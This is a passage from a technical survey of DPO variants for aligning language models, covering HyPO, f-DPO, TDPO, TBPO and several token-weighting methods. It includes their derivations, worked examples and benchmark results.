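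### HyPO: ignoring the reference model when it is wrong

SimPO drops the reference model for every pair. Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), the method in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, ignores it only where it favours the rejected response. On such pairs, DPO's gradient can fade while the policy still makes the rejected response more likely, which the paper calls premature satisfaction. With $\delta$ again standing for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, HyPO changes DPO's margin from $\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}})$ to

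$$\beta\big(\delta_\theta - \max(0, \delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −30 and training has raised $\delta_\theta$ to −10, the gradient weight at β = 0.1 is 0.12 under DPO and 0.73 under HyPO. If the reference model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, HyPO and DPO are identical.

A better reference model reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even a Llama-3-8B model trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

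The clearest test trained the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B with DPO and HyPO under identical settings. The policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 55.9% of evaluation pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, and training took about the same time.

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but that figure combines the change to the reference term with an extra target margin and a reference model already trained with SimPO. Over four AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama models, the full method led DPO by 8.9 points on average. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the reference term accounts for about half of the full method's lead.

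Because $\delta$ uses total log-probabilities, length alone can make a long chosen response appear less likely than a short rejected one. HyPO may then push hardest on pairs whose chosen response is longer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the full recipe raised the raw win rate from 31.4% to 47.9%, but the length-corrected win rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%. The other three models in the main comparison show no such discrepancy.

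At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 whatever the value of β, but under HyPO the weight can depend on β. A pair with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -30$ starts with a weight of 0.95 at β = 0.1 and 0.57 at β = 0.01. HyPO is also less protected against wrong labels. When a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, DPO reduces the pair's weight early, but HyPO keeps training on the mistake. HyPO is therefore better suited to data whose labels have already been checked.

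## Constraining divergence token by token

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the two responses. But the model assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, and training can distort this distribution even as the loss improves. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a term that compares the full distributions of the policy and the reference model at every position. The method, TDPO, is designed to fit human preferences better while keeping the model's answers varied.

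### Changing the divergence: f-DPO

An earlier method, f-DPO, tried to preserve variety by changing the penalty for drift. Reverse KL, the penalty in RLHF and DPO, costs a policy little when it drops some of the reference model's answers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced it with other f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. Each applies a convex function $f$ to the probability ratio $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and averages the result over the reference model's samples. The usual derivation then leads to the loss

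$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_c) - \beta f'(u_r)\big)$$

where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. For reverse KL, $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, which gives plain DPO. For forward KL, $f'(u) = -1/u$. The derivation works only if $f'$ is undefined at zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability. Otherwise the reward contains an unknown term that differs between responses and does not cancel. This rules out some common divergences, such as total variation.

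Forward KL makes training stop much earlier. If β is 0.1 and the chosen response keeps its original probability, the margin reaches 2 once the rejected response is 21 times less likely than at the start. Under DPO, the same margin requires the rejected response to be almost 500 million times less likely.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and sampled 25 answers to each test prompt. In the table, predictive entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability as it writes, and self-BLEU measures how much wording the answers to a prompt share. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a compromise between the two directions of KL.

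| Divergence | Accuracy | Predictive entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (plain DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Forward KL gave the most varied answers but cost 13 points of accuracy, while Jensen-Shannon changed little in either respect.

Forward KL does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit for reinforcement learning with a forward KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If the best strategy for solving a problem has a reward at least $\Delta$ higher than any other, and the reference model uses it with probability $\nu$, the other strategies together keep at most $\beta(1-\nu)/\Delta$ of the probability. With $\nu = 0.5$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, their share falls from 50% to at most 5%. Reverse KL would leave them far less, about 0.005%.

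Variety is not always useful. In reinforcement learning on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL than with forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random.

The effect of a forward KL also depends on which distribution the model is trained to cover. Lambert points out that SFT minimises a forward KL too, yet can erase more of a model's earlier knowledge than reinforcement learning does. SFT trains the model to cover its training data, which can draw probability away from everything else. In f-DPO and TDPO, the forward KL instead trains the policy to cover the reference model's output.

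### How TDPO values each token

Zeng and colleagues treat generation as a sequence of decisions. At position $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the decision is the next token $y_t$. The reward for a response is the sum of the rewards $R_t$ for its tokens.

Three quantities from reinforcement learning describe the choice of the next token. $Q(s,z)$ is the expected total reward if the model writes token $z$ in state $s$ and the reference model writes the rest. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,z)$ when the reference model chooses $z$. The advantage, $A(s,z) = Q(s,z) - V(s)$, measures how much better $z$ is than the reference model's average choice.

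Writing a token yields its reward and leads to the next state, so $Q(s_t,y_t) = R_t + V(s_{t+1})$. Each reward therefore equals $A(s_t,y_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$. Adding these up along a response cancels every intermediate $V$ and leaves

$$r(x,y) = V(x) + \sum_t A(s_t,y_t)$$

The two responses of a pair share $V(x)$, so under the Bradley-Terry model the preference depends only on the difference between their summed advantages.

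TDPO's objective is to maximise the average advantage in every state, minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. The solution has the same form as in DPO, but for single tokens:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,z)/\beta}$$

Solving for $Q$ gives β times the token's log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(s)$. In DPO, the normalising term depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two responses. Here it depends on the text so far, which differs between the two responses once they diverge, so it does not cancel.

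Writing the advantage as $Q - V$ removes it. $V(s)$ is an average of $Q(s,z)$ over tokens, so it contains the same $\beta\log Z(s)$, and the subtraction eliminates both. $V(s)$ also contains β times the average log-ratio over the reference model's tokens, which equals minus β times the forward KL divergence. The advantage is therefore

$$A(s,z) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

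The objective penalises reverse KL, but the formula for the advantage contains forward KL. Summing the forward KL over all positions in a response gives its sequential KL divergence, written $D_c$ for the chosen response and $D_r$ for the rejected one.

### Two versions of the loss

Let $u$ now stand for DPO's margin, and let $\delta = \beta(D_r - D_c)$. The first version of TDPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\log\sigma(u - \delta)$$

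Minimising this loss keeps the policy close to the reference model along the rejected response, but it also rewards divergence along the chosen one. Zeng and colleagues judged that this would speed up training at the cost of stability. Their second version therefore treats $D_c$ as a constant when computing the gradient, an operation called stop-gradient (sg), and adds a coefficient α:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\log\sigma\Big(u - \alpha\beta\big(D_r - \mathrm{sg}(D_c)\big)\Big)$$

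$D_c$ still affects the size of each step, but training no longer pushes it up. The derivation supports only the first loss, so the second is a practical modification.

The gradients show why the change helps. As in the explanation of squeezing, suppose training can adjust token scores directly. DPO raises the score of a chosen token by an amount proportional to one minus its probability under the policy, so the increase shrinks as that probability approaches one. The first version of TDPO uses the reference model's probability instead. If a token has a probability of 50% under the reference model and 99% under the policy, the increase is proportional to 0.5 rather than 0.01. In the second version, the increase shrinks as it does in DPO.

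For rejected responses, the divergence term counteracts squeezing. DPO raises the scores of all tokens except the rejected one in proportion to the policy's probabilities. The second version of TDPO raises them in proportion to a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, $(1-\alpha)\pi_\theta + \alpha\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With α = 0.5, half of the increase is proportional to the reference model's probabilities.

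### A two-position example

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The chosen response is AA and the rejected one is BB. The reference model gives each token a probability of 50% in every state, and training has changed the policy as follows.

| Text after the prompt | Policy's probabilities, A and B | Forward KL | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60%, 40% | 0.02 | Both |
| A | 60%, 40% | 0.02 | Chosen |
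| B | 90%, 10% | 0.51 | Rejected |

The sequential KL divergence is 0.04 for the chosen response and 0.53 for the rejected one. The first position contributes equally to both, so the difference of 0.49 comes from the second position. With β = 1, DPO's margin is 2.20. The first version of TDPO lowers it to 1.71, and the second version, with α = 0.5, lowers it to 1.95.

In the second version, the lower margin raises the gradient weight from 0.10 to 0.12. At the second position, the push on the chosen token's score grows from 0.040 to 0.050, while the push against the rejected token's score shrinks from 0.090 to 0.087. The balance shifts modestly towards the chosen response.

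The second version also acts at positions where the two responses share the same text so far. The divergences there cancel in the value of the loss, but their gradients do not, because stop-gradient blocks only one of them. The loss therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference model at these positions, which plain DPO does not do.

TDPO does not rule out likelihood displacement, because its margin still gives the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses the same coefficient. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with equal coefficients, the push on the rejected response can outweigh the push on the chosen one.

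### TDPO's experiments

The experiments date from 2024 and used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to continue IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Under DPO, sequential KL divergence grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The second version of TDPO kept the two closer together, and the first version did so less effectively. Both versions reached higher rewards than DPO at similar levels of divergence. Values of α from 1 to 5 made the reward harder to improve, so Zeng and colleagues used 0.5 in the other experiments.

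Next, they trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues. They measured accuracy against the chosen responses in the test set, and diversity as the predictive entropy of 25 sampled answers per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.33% | 4.915 |

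The second version came first on both measures, so it seems to avoid the trade-off seen in f-DPO. But the DPO baseline looks weak. With the same base model and dataset, Wang and colleagues reported 67.19% for plain DPO, almost the same accuracy as TDPO's second version. Their forward KL figure, 54.30%, is close to the one in this table, so a general difference in evaluation is less likely to explain the gap between the DPO results. The gain in entropy does not depend on that comparison, although the two papers report entropy on different scales.

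Zeng and colleagues also tested the HH models on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. TDPO's second version had a higher win rate than the SFT model, PPO, DPO and the first version.

TDPO needs the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would mean storing 20 million numbers for a 200-token response, whereas DPO needs only one. In practice, the reference model therefore has to stay in memory during training.

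### Whether plain DPO already learns token values

Treating generation as a sequence of decisions does not by itself require a divergence term. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the same description and arrive at plain DPO. They define the value of a state differently. TDPO's $Q$ and $V$ assume that the reference model will write the rest of the response, whereas their $V^*$ assumes that the best policy will, and it includes the KL penalties still to come. The best policy then satisfies

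$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = R_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Adding this up over a response cancels every value except that of the prompt, which both responses share. The margin is therefore exactly DPO's.

The two definitions can favour different tokens. Suppose that after a first token A, the reference model is equally likely to continue with an answer worth 1 or an answer worth 0, while after B every continuation is worth 0.6. With β = 0.1, TDPO's ideal policy makes B 2.7 times as likely as A relative to the reference model, because A is worth only 0.5 on average. By the same measure, the best RLHF policy makes A about 27 times as likely as B, because it can learn to follow A with the better answer. The divergence term therefore comes from TDPO's shorter-sighted objective, and its absence from DPO is not an error.

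The equation also means that a token's log-ratio under the best policy reflects how much that token improved or worsened the expected outcome. DPO could therefore learn which tokens matter, even though its labels apply to whole responses. It gives every token in a pair the same gradient weight, but filler words appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so the updates to them can cancel over many pairs. Errors appear mainly in rejected responses, so the updates against them accumulate.

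The evidence that this happens is suggestive. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on summaries of forum posts, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The model's token-level implicit rewards changed mainly at the two errors. This qualitative example does not measure how often DPO assigns credit correctly.

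They also tested beam search, which extends several likely partial responses at once and keeps the best. If log-probabilities reflect token values, searching for likely responses should find better ones. With five beams, win rates on 256 test prompts rose by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which suggests that the learned values are unreliable under heavy search.

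### A preference at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenRatio* that TDPO is not really token-level, because it still fits a Bradley-Terry model to whole responses and only spreads the result over tokens. A poor early token can therefore go uncorrected if later tokens make the total margin large enough. Ji and Wan (2026) object more broadly in *TLRS-DPO* that most DPO variants add up token log-probabilities as if every token were equally informative. This applies to TDPO's log-ratios too, although its divergence term varies by position. Weighting schemes directly address this equal treatment of tokens.

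Nguyen and colleagues' answer is Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which treats every position as a separate comparison. It compares the chosen response's next token, given the chosen text so far, with the rejected response's next token, given the rejected text so far. One version, TBPO-A, uses the margin

$$m_t = \beta\big(\rho_{c,t} - \rho_{r,t}\big) - \beta\big(\mathrm{KL}_{r,t} - \mathrm{KL}_{c,t}\big)$$

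where $\rho_{c,t}$ and $\rho_{r,t}$ are the log-ratios of the two tokens at position $t$, and the KL terms are the forward divergences there. This is one position's share of TDPO's $u - \delta$. TDPO adds up the shares and applies the loss once, whereas TBPO-A applies the loss at every position and averages. The code printed in TDPO's appendix also omits the sum over positions, so anyone copying it would train with a loss closer to TBPO-A than to TDPO.

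The other version, TBPO-Q, uses the normalising terms $\log Z(s)$ instead of the KL terms to correct for the difference between the two texts. A small network attached to the language model predicts $\log Z(s)$.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with enough model capacity, minimising their loss recovers the best policy for TDPO's token-level objective. The proof relies on a questionable preference model, which defines the probability that a response wins as the product of the probabilities that each of its tokens wins. With two token positions at even odds, each response wins with probability 25%, and half the time neither wins. Pairing tokens by position is also somewhat arbitrary, since the tenth tokens of two answers may be unrelated, and the loss ignores any tokens beyond the length of the shorter response.

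TBPO can use DPO's logistic loss, but the experiments used another loss from the Bregman family. At the published settings, that loss has a gradient weight of $(1+e^{-m_t})/4$. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, as in DPO, but it never drops below 0.25, so training keeps widening margins that are already large.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two larger models on versions of UltraFeedback. The table shows the average score over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and training time relative to DPO.

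| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 55.59 | 63.82 | – |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1.00 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 1.33 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 1.41 |

TDPO beat DPO on Llama but trailed it on Mistral because of GSM8K, where TDPO scored 28.7% and DPO 34.9%. Their averages on the other five benchmarks were almost the same. Both versions of TBPO led on both models, but the published standard errors cover only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs.

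The correction for the two texts accounts for most of TBPO's lead over TDPO. Without it, the Llama model averaged 68.37, 0.5 points above TDPO and about 2 below the full method. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training pairs, TBPO's average fell by almost 3 points, slightly below the average for TDPO trained on clean data. They did not train the other methods on the noisy labels, so it is unclear whether TBPO is more or less sensitive to noise than they are.

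On MT-Bench, TBPO-Q had win rates of 66% and 68% against TDPO, according to two language-model judges. Nguyen and colleagues also measured diversity on 100 prompts after this one stage of training. TBPO had the best combination of predictive entropy, self-BLEU and vocabulary range. TDPO, like DPO, had lower entropy and more shared wording than the SFT model, so TDPO's large diversity advantage on Pythia-2.8B may not carry over to larger models.

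## Giving tokens unequal weight

DPO and TDPO both give every token's log-ratio the same weight, so they push down the acceptable tokens in a rejected answer along with the mistake. Token-weighting methods multiply each log-ratio by a number that is meant to reflect how much the token contributed to the preference. The loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t \omega_{c,t}\,\rho_{c,t} \;-\; \beta\sum_t \omega_{r,t}\,\rho_{r,t}\Big)$$

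where $\rho_{c,t}$ and $\rho_{r,t}$ are the log-ratios of the tokens at position $t$ in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\omega_{c,t}$ and $\omega_{r,t}$ are their weights. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. Most methods treat the weights as constants when computing the gradient, so the push on a token is DPO's usual push times its weight.

The weighted loss no longer follows exactly from the RLHF objective. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the DPO derivation requires the logarithm of a ratio between two probability distributions, and a weighted sum of log-ratios is not one. The support for weighting is therefore mostly experimental.

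### Two answers that differ in one digit

Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 17 apples and buys 26 more. How many does she have?" The chosen answer is "Ann has 43 apples." and the rejected one is "Ann has 53 apples." If every digit is a separate token, each answer has six tokens and they differ only in the third. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight at the start of training is 0.5, so DPO scales each token's gradient by 0.05. A weighting method might give the third token a weight of 3 and the other five 0.6, which keeps the average at 1.

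| Token | DPO, chosen | DPO, rejected | Weighted, chosen | Weighted, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann", "has" (each) | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| "4" or "5" | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| "3", "apples", "." (each) | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

The text before "Ann" and "has" is the same in both answers, so the two pushes on each token cancel exactly. The last three tokens follow different digits, so their pushes do not cancel. DPO makes "apples" more likely after "43" and less likely after "53", although it is the right word after either number. The wrong digit receives a quarter of the remaining downward push under DPO and five eighths under the weighted loss. In a long solution with an early mistake, the mistake's share under DPO would be far smaller.

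The table overstates the harm to predictable tokens because the same push changes a token's score less when the token is already likely. The change is 14 times as large for "5", which has a probability of 30%, as for "apples", which has a probability of 95%.

### A pair of contrasting models: TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate each token's reward by comparing two models, one that leans towards good responses and one that leans towards bad ones. The procedure has four steps:

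1. Build the two models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. Liu and colleagues tried three ways: giving the original model opposite prompts, running SFT on the chosen and on the rejected responses, and running DPO once with the normal labels and once with the labels swapped.
2. For every token in the dataset, compute $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$ and clamp it between a lower and an upper limit, so that a few extreme tokens do not dominate.
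3. Turn the result into a weight, $\omega_t = k\,e^{\mu\,\cdot\,\text{clamped log-ratio}}$. The setting μ is positive for chosen responses and negative for rejected ones, so good tokens count more in the former and bad tokens in the latter.
4. Train with the weighted loss, to which TIS-DPO adds a weighted version of TDPO's divergence term.

Dutulescu and colleagues give the original settings as μ = ±1, with the log-ratio limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. Suppose $k = 1$ and the correct digit "4" appears in a chosen response. If $\pi^+$ gives it a probability of 80% and $\pi^-$ gives it 40%, its weight is 2. If the wrong digit "5" appears in a rejected response with probabilities of 10% and 50%, the log-ratio is −1.6, but the clamp raises it to −0.5 and the weight is 1.65. A token to which both models assign the same probability has a weight of 1. The maximum weight is about 4.5 in a chosen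 response but only 1.65 in a rejected one, however clear the mistake.

The derivation starts from an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward. Real data does not have this property, so Liu and colleagues use importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution by reweighting samples from another. The correction divides each token's reward by $\omega_t$. In an objective with a KL penalty, this has the same effect as multiplying β by $\omega_t$, which is why the weight multiplies the log-ratio. Equal rewards seem an odd ideal for the apple problem, where one digit decides which answer is better.

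Liu and colleagues report clear gains on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, and the DPO-trained pair of models worked best. The version using that pair averaged 41.3 in Dutulescu and colleagues' later comparison on mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, compared with 41.0 for plain DPO.

### Token rewards from an earlier DPO run: SePO and TGDPO

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' argument that DPO learns token values suggests a simpler source of weights. Selective Preference Optimization (SePO), from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, runs DPO on a small model and uses the result to decide which tokens a larger model should learn from:

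1. Train a small model with SFT, then with DPO. Yang and colleagues call the result the oracle. Theirs had about 1 billion parameters.
2. Score every token in the preference data by its log-probability under the oracle minus its log-probability under the small SFT model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. All other tokens get a weight of zero.
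4. Train the larger model to raise the average log-probability of the kept chosen tokens above that of the kept rejected tokens. This is SimPO's loss without the target margin.

On Llama-2-13B-Chat, SePO had a length-corrected win rate of 17.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.4% for SimPO and 13.7% for DPO. SimPO is the fairer comparison because its loss is nearly the same as SePO's. The benefit was clearer with poor data. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on Anthropic's older HH dialogues, DPO lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%.

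Experiments that vary the share of tokens kept give less support for selecting tokens. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the win rate rose from 8.4% when SePO kept 10% of the tokens to 14.8% when it kept half, then stayed near 14.7% as the share increased further. Keeping half the tokens therefore worked about as well as keeping nearly all of them. SePO was also weaker on mathematics and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that learning from scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

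Training with a poor oracle can leave a policy worse than it was before training. This happened to a 1.1-billion-parameter policy when its oracle had seen less than 40% of the preference data. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter policies, the thresholds were 50% and 70%.

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the tokens and gives each a graded weight based on its implicit reward $\hat r_t$ after a first DPO run. In the second run, a token's weight is $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in a chosen response and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in a rejected one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 41.7% with DPO to 43.9%, and the largest gain on any model was 6.2 points.

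The weights may not be responsible for these gains. At β = 0.01 and α = 0.5, a token that the first run made 2.7 times as likely has a weight of only 1.005, unless the code rescales the rewards. Zhu and colleagues also took the token rewards from a much weaker DPO model, trained with β = 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the win rate fell only to 42.8%. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact weights hardly matter. The same change in β shifted plain DPO's win rate by 6.9 points, three times TGDPO's lead.

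The theory also has a gap. Unequal weights leave a normalising term that does not cancel between the two responses. Zhu and colleagues drop it, arguing that adding a constant inside the sigmoid does not change which policy scores higher. That is true for one pair, but across many pairs such a constant changes how much each pair influences training. SimPO's target margin is a constant of the same kind, and it affects the result.

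### Confidence, position and similarity

Other methods take their weights from signals that require little computation. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) modify SimPO to train only on tokens whose probability under the current policy is below the average for the response. They found that these tokens have much larger gradients than the rest. In one of their examples, where a model sorts numbers, the first digit of "22" can count as uncertain, but the second does not, because it is an obvious continuation.

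Since confident tokens contribute little to the gradient, much of ConfPO's effect may come from averaging over fewer tokens. If it keeps 40% of them, each has 2.5 times its usual weight. A token can also be improbable without being decisive, as when it is an unusual but harmless word. In rejected responses, ConfPO concentrates on improbable tokens, where Ren and Sutherland's analysis predicts the most squeezing. Gate-DPO, by contrast, weakens the push on improbable responses. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless report that ConfPO outperforms uniform weighting on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

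D2PO, the method in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), gives tokens less weight the later they appear in the response. If the weight shrank by 2% per token, the hundredth token would count about 14% as much as the first. Early words often determine the direction of an answer, but in a long calculation this weighting may give too little weight to a final digit that determines whether the answer is correct.

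*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (OTPO, 2025) weights tokens by comparing the two responses. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets so that the total distance between them is smallest, and measures distance between the tokens' hidden states. Tokens with a related counterpart in the other response get more weight and extraneous ones get less, which keeps the comparison to content that both responses address. Another method, AAO, instead reduces the weight of tokens that have a close match, to avoid raising and lowering the probability of the same content at once.

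### Attention from the model's own verdict

In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the reference model to choose the better of the two responses and record which tokens it attends to when it answers "A" or "B". Their method, AttentionPO, averages the last layer's attention over both orders of the responses and scales it so that the average weight is 1. It then sets the first token's weight to 1, because language models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is.

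The comparison covers two versions of Llama-3-8B, one after SFT only and one after full instruction tuning. AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates.

| Method | SFT version, AlpacaEval | SFT version, Arena-Hard | Instruct version, AlpacaEval | Instruct version, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.2% | 9.9% | 33.6% | 37.6% |
| DPO | 22.9% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
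| SimPO | 32.3% | 47.0% | 56.8% | 54.9% |
| TI-DPO | 9.9% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| OTPO | 24.2% | 46.3% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| AttentionPO | 21.6% | 49.7% | 60.8% | 52.1% |

AttentionPO had the best average rank, but it trailed plain DPO in two of the four columns. The baselines were reasonably strong. For DPO and SimPO, Huang and colleagues used models that Meng and colleagues had trained with tuned settings. Huang and colleagues used the original settings for OTPO and tuned β, learning rate and numerical precision for TI-DPO. For AttentionPO, they chose β from four values.

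Swapping the token weights between the two models gives better evidence that the weights matter. The SFT version's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.6% to 27.0% when it used attention from the stronger Instruct version. The Instruct version's win rate fell from 60.8% to 48.5%, slightly below plain DPO, when it used attention from the weaker SFT version.

### Gradients: TI-DPO and GAW-PO

TI-DPO, which Yang, Lin and colleagues published in 2026, combines a bell curve over token positions with a gradient that measures how strongly the model's output depends on each token. Dutulescu and colleagues object that this does not show whether pushing a token down would interfere with learning the chosen response. Their own method, GAW-PO, estimates that directly and changes only the weights of rejected tokens:

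1. Compute the gradient that would make the chosen response more likely, and average these gradients over the whole dataset to get a general direction as well. To save computation, GAW-PO uses the gradients of a small adapter attached to the SFT model.
2. For each rejected token, compute the gradient that would make it more likely, and take its inner product with both directions. The larger of the two results is the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that pushing this token down would partly undo the learning of good responses.
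3. Divide each score by the largest absolute score in the response and set $\omega_t = \sigma(-s_t/\max|s|)$.
4. Run DPO with these weights fixed and all chosen tokens at a weight of 1.

The sigmoid's input is always between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. In the apple example, the wrong digit might have a weight of 0.73 and the other rejected tokens 0.27. The push on the wrong digit is then −0.037 instead of −0.05, and the push on "apples" is −0.013. Because the chosen side keeps its full weight, the pushes on "Ann" and "has" no longer cancel, and each token gets a net upward push of 0.037. GAW-PO therefore combines token credit with a general weakening of the rejected side, which is similar to the weakening in DPO-Shift.

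Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model on 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks, with three seeds per method. In a separate experiment at a very low β, they compared GAW-PO with two controls that lowered the weights of rejected tokens by the same average amount. One control gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other drew the weights at random.

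| Experiment | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | No further training | 39.86 |
| Main comparison | DPO | 41.02 |
| Main comparison | TI-DPO | 40.91 |
| Main comparison | TIS-DPO | 41.34 |
| Main comparison | GAW-PO | 41.99 |
| β = 0.002 | Random weights | 44.46 |
| β = 0.002 | Uniform weights | 45.73 |
| β = 0.002 | GAW-PO | 47.82 |

GAW-PO came first on eight of the 11 benchmarks in the main comparison, but fell below the starting model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It beat DPO by 0.97 points, but its higher learning rate may explain much of that lead. GAW-PO used a rate of 10⁻⁵, five times that of DPO and most other baselines. The baselines used settings from the original papers or their official code and were not retuned for this model. When Dutulescu and colleagues varied β with the same learning rate for both methods, DPO and GAW-PO behaved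 similarly at the larger values of β.

The difference is far larger at low β. DPO did best around β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, and its result there was higher than DPO's at any β. The controls show that a weaker push on rejected responses accounts for most of GAW-PO's stability at low β. Choosing the right tokens added 2.1 points over uniform weights. More than half of that came from one programming test, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and uniform weights scored 62.4. Over the other ten benchmarks, the advantage averaged 1.0 point.

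### Weights that change during training: Se-DPO

All the methods above except ConfPO fix their weights before training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, argue that such weights go out of date. They tracked each token's implicit reward during a DPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the tokens with the largest rewards early in training overlapped by only 56% with those late in training.

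Se-DPO runs plain DPO for about the first 4% of training steps. After that, a tiny neural network computes each token's weight at every step from the size of the token's current implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that position. High entropy means the reference model was unsure, which makes the implicit reward noisier. Se-DPO scales the weights to average 1 within each response and trains the network together with the policy on the same loss. Training takes about 7% longer than with DPO.

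The abstract reports gains over DPO of up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Both are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they come from separate runs that used labels from different reward models, ArmoRM and PairRM. The AlpacaEval figures in the table are raw win rates.

| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
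| PairRM | TGDPO | 43.9% | 34.3% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

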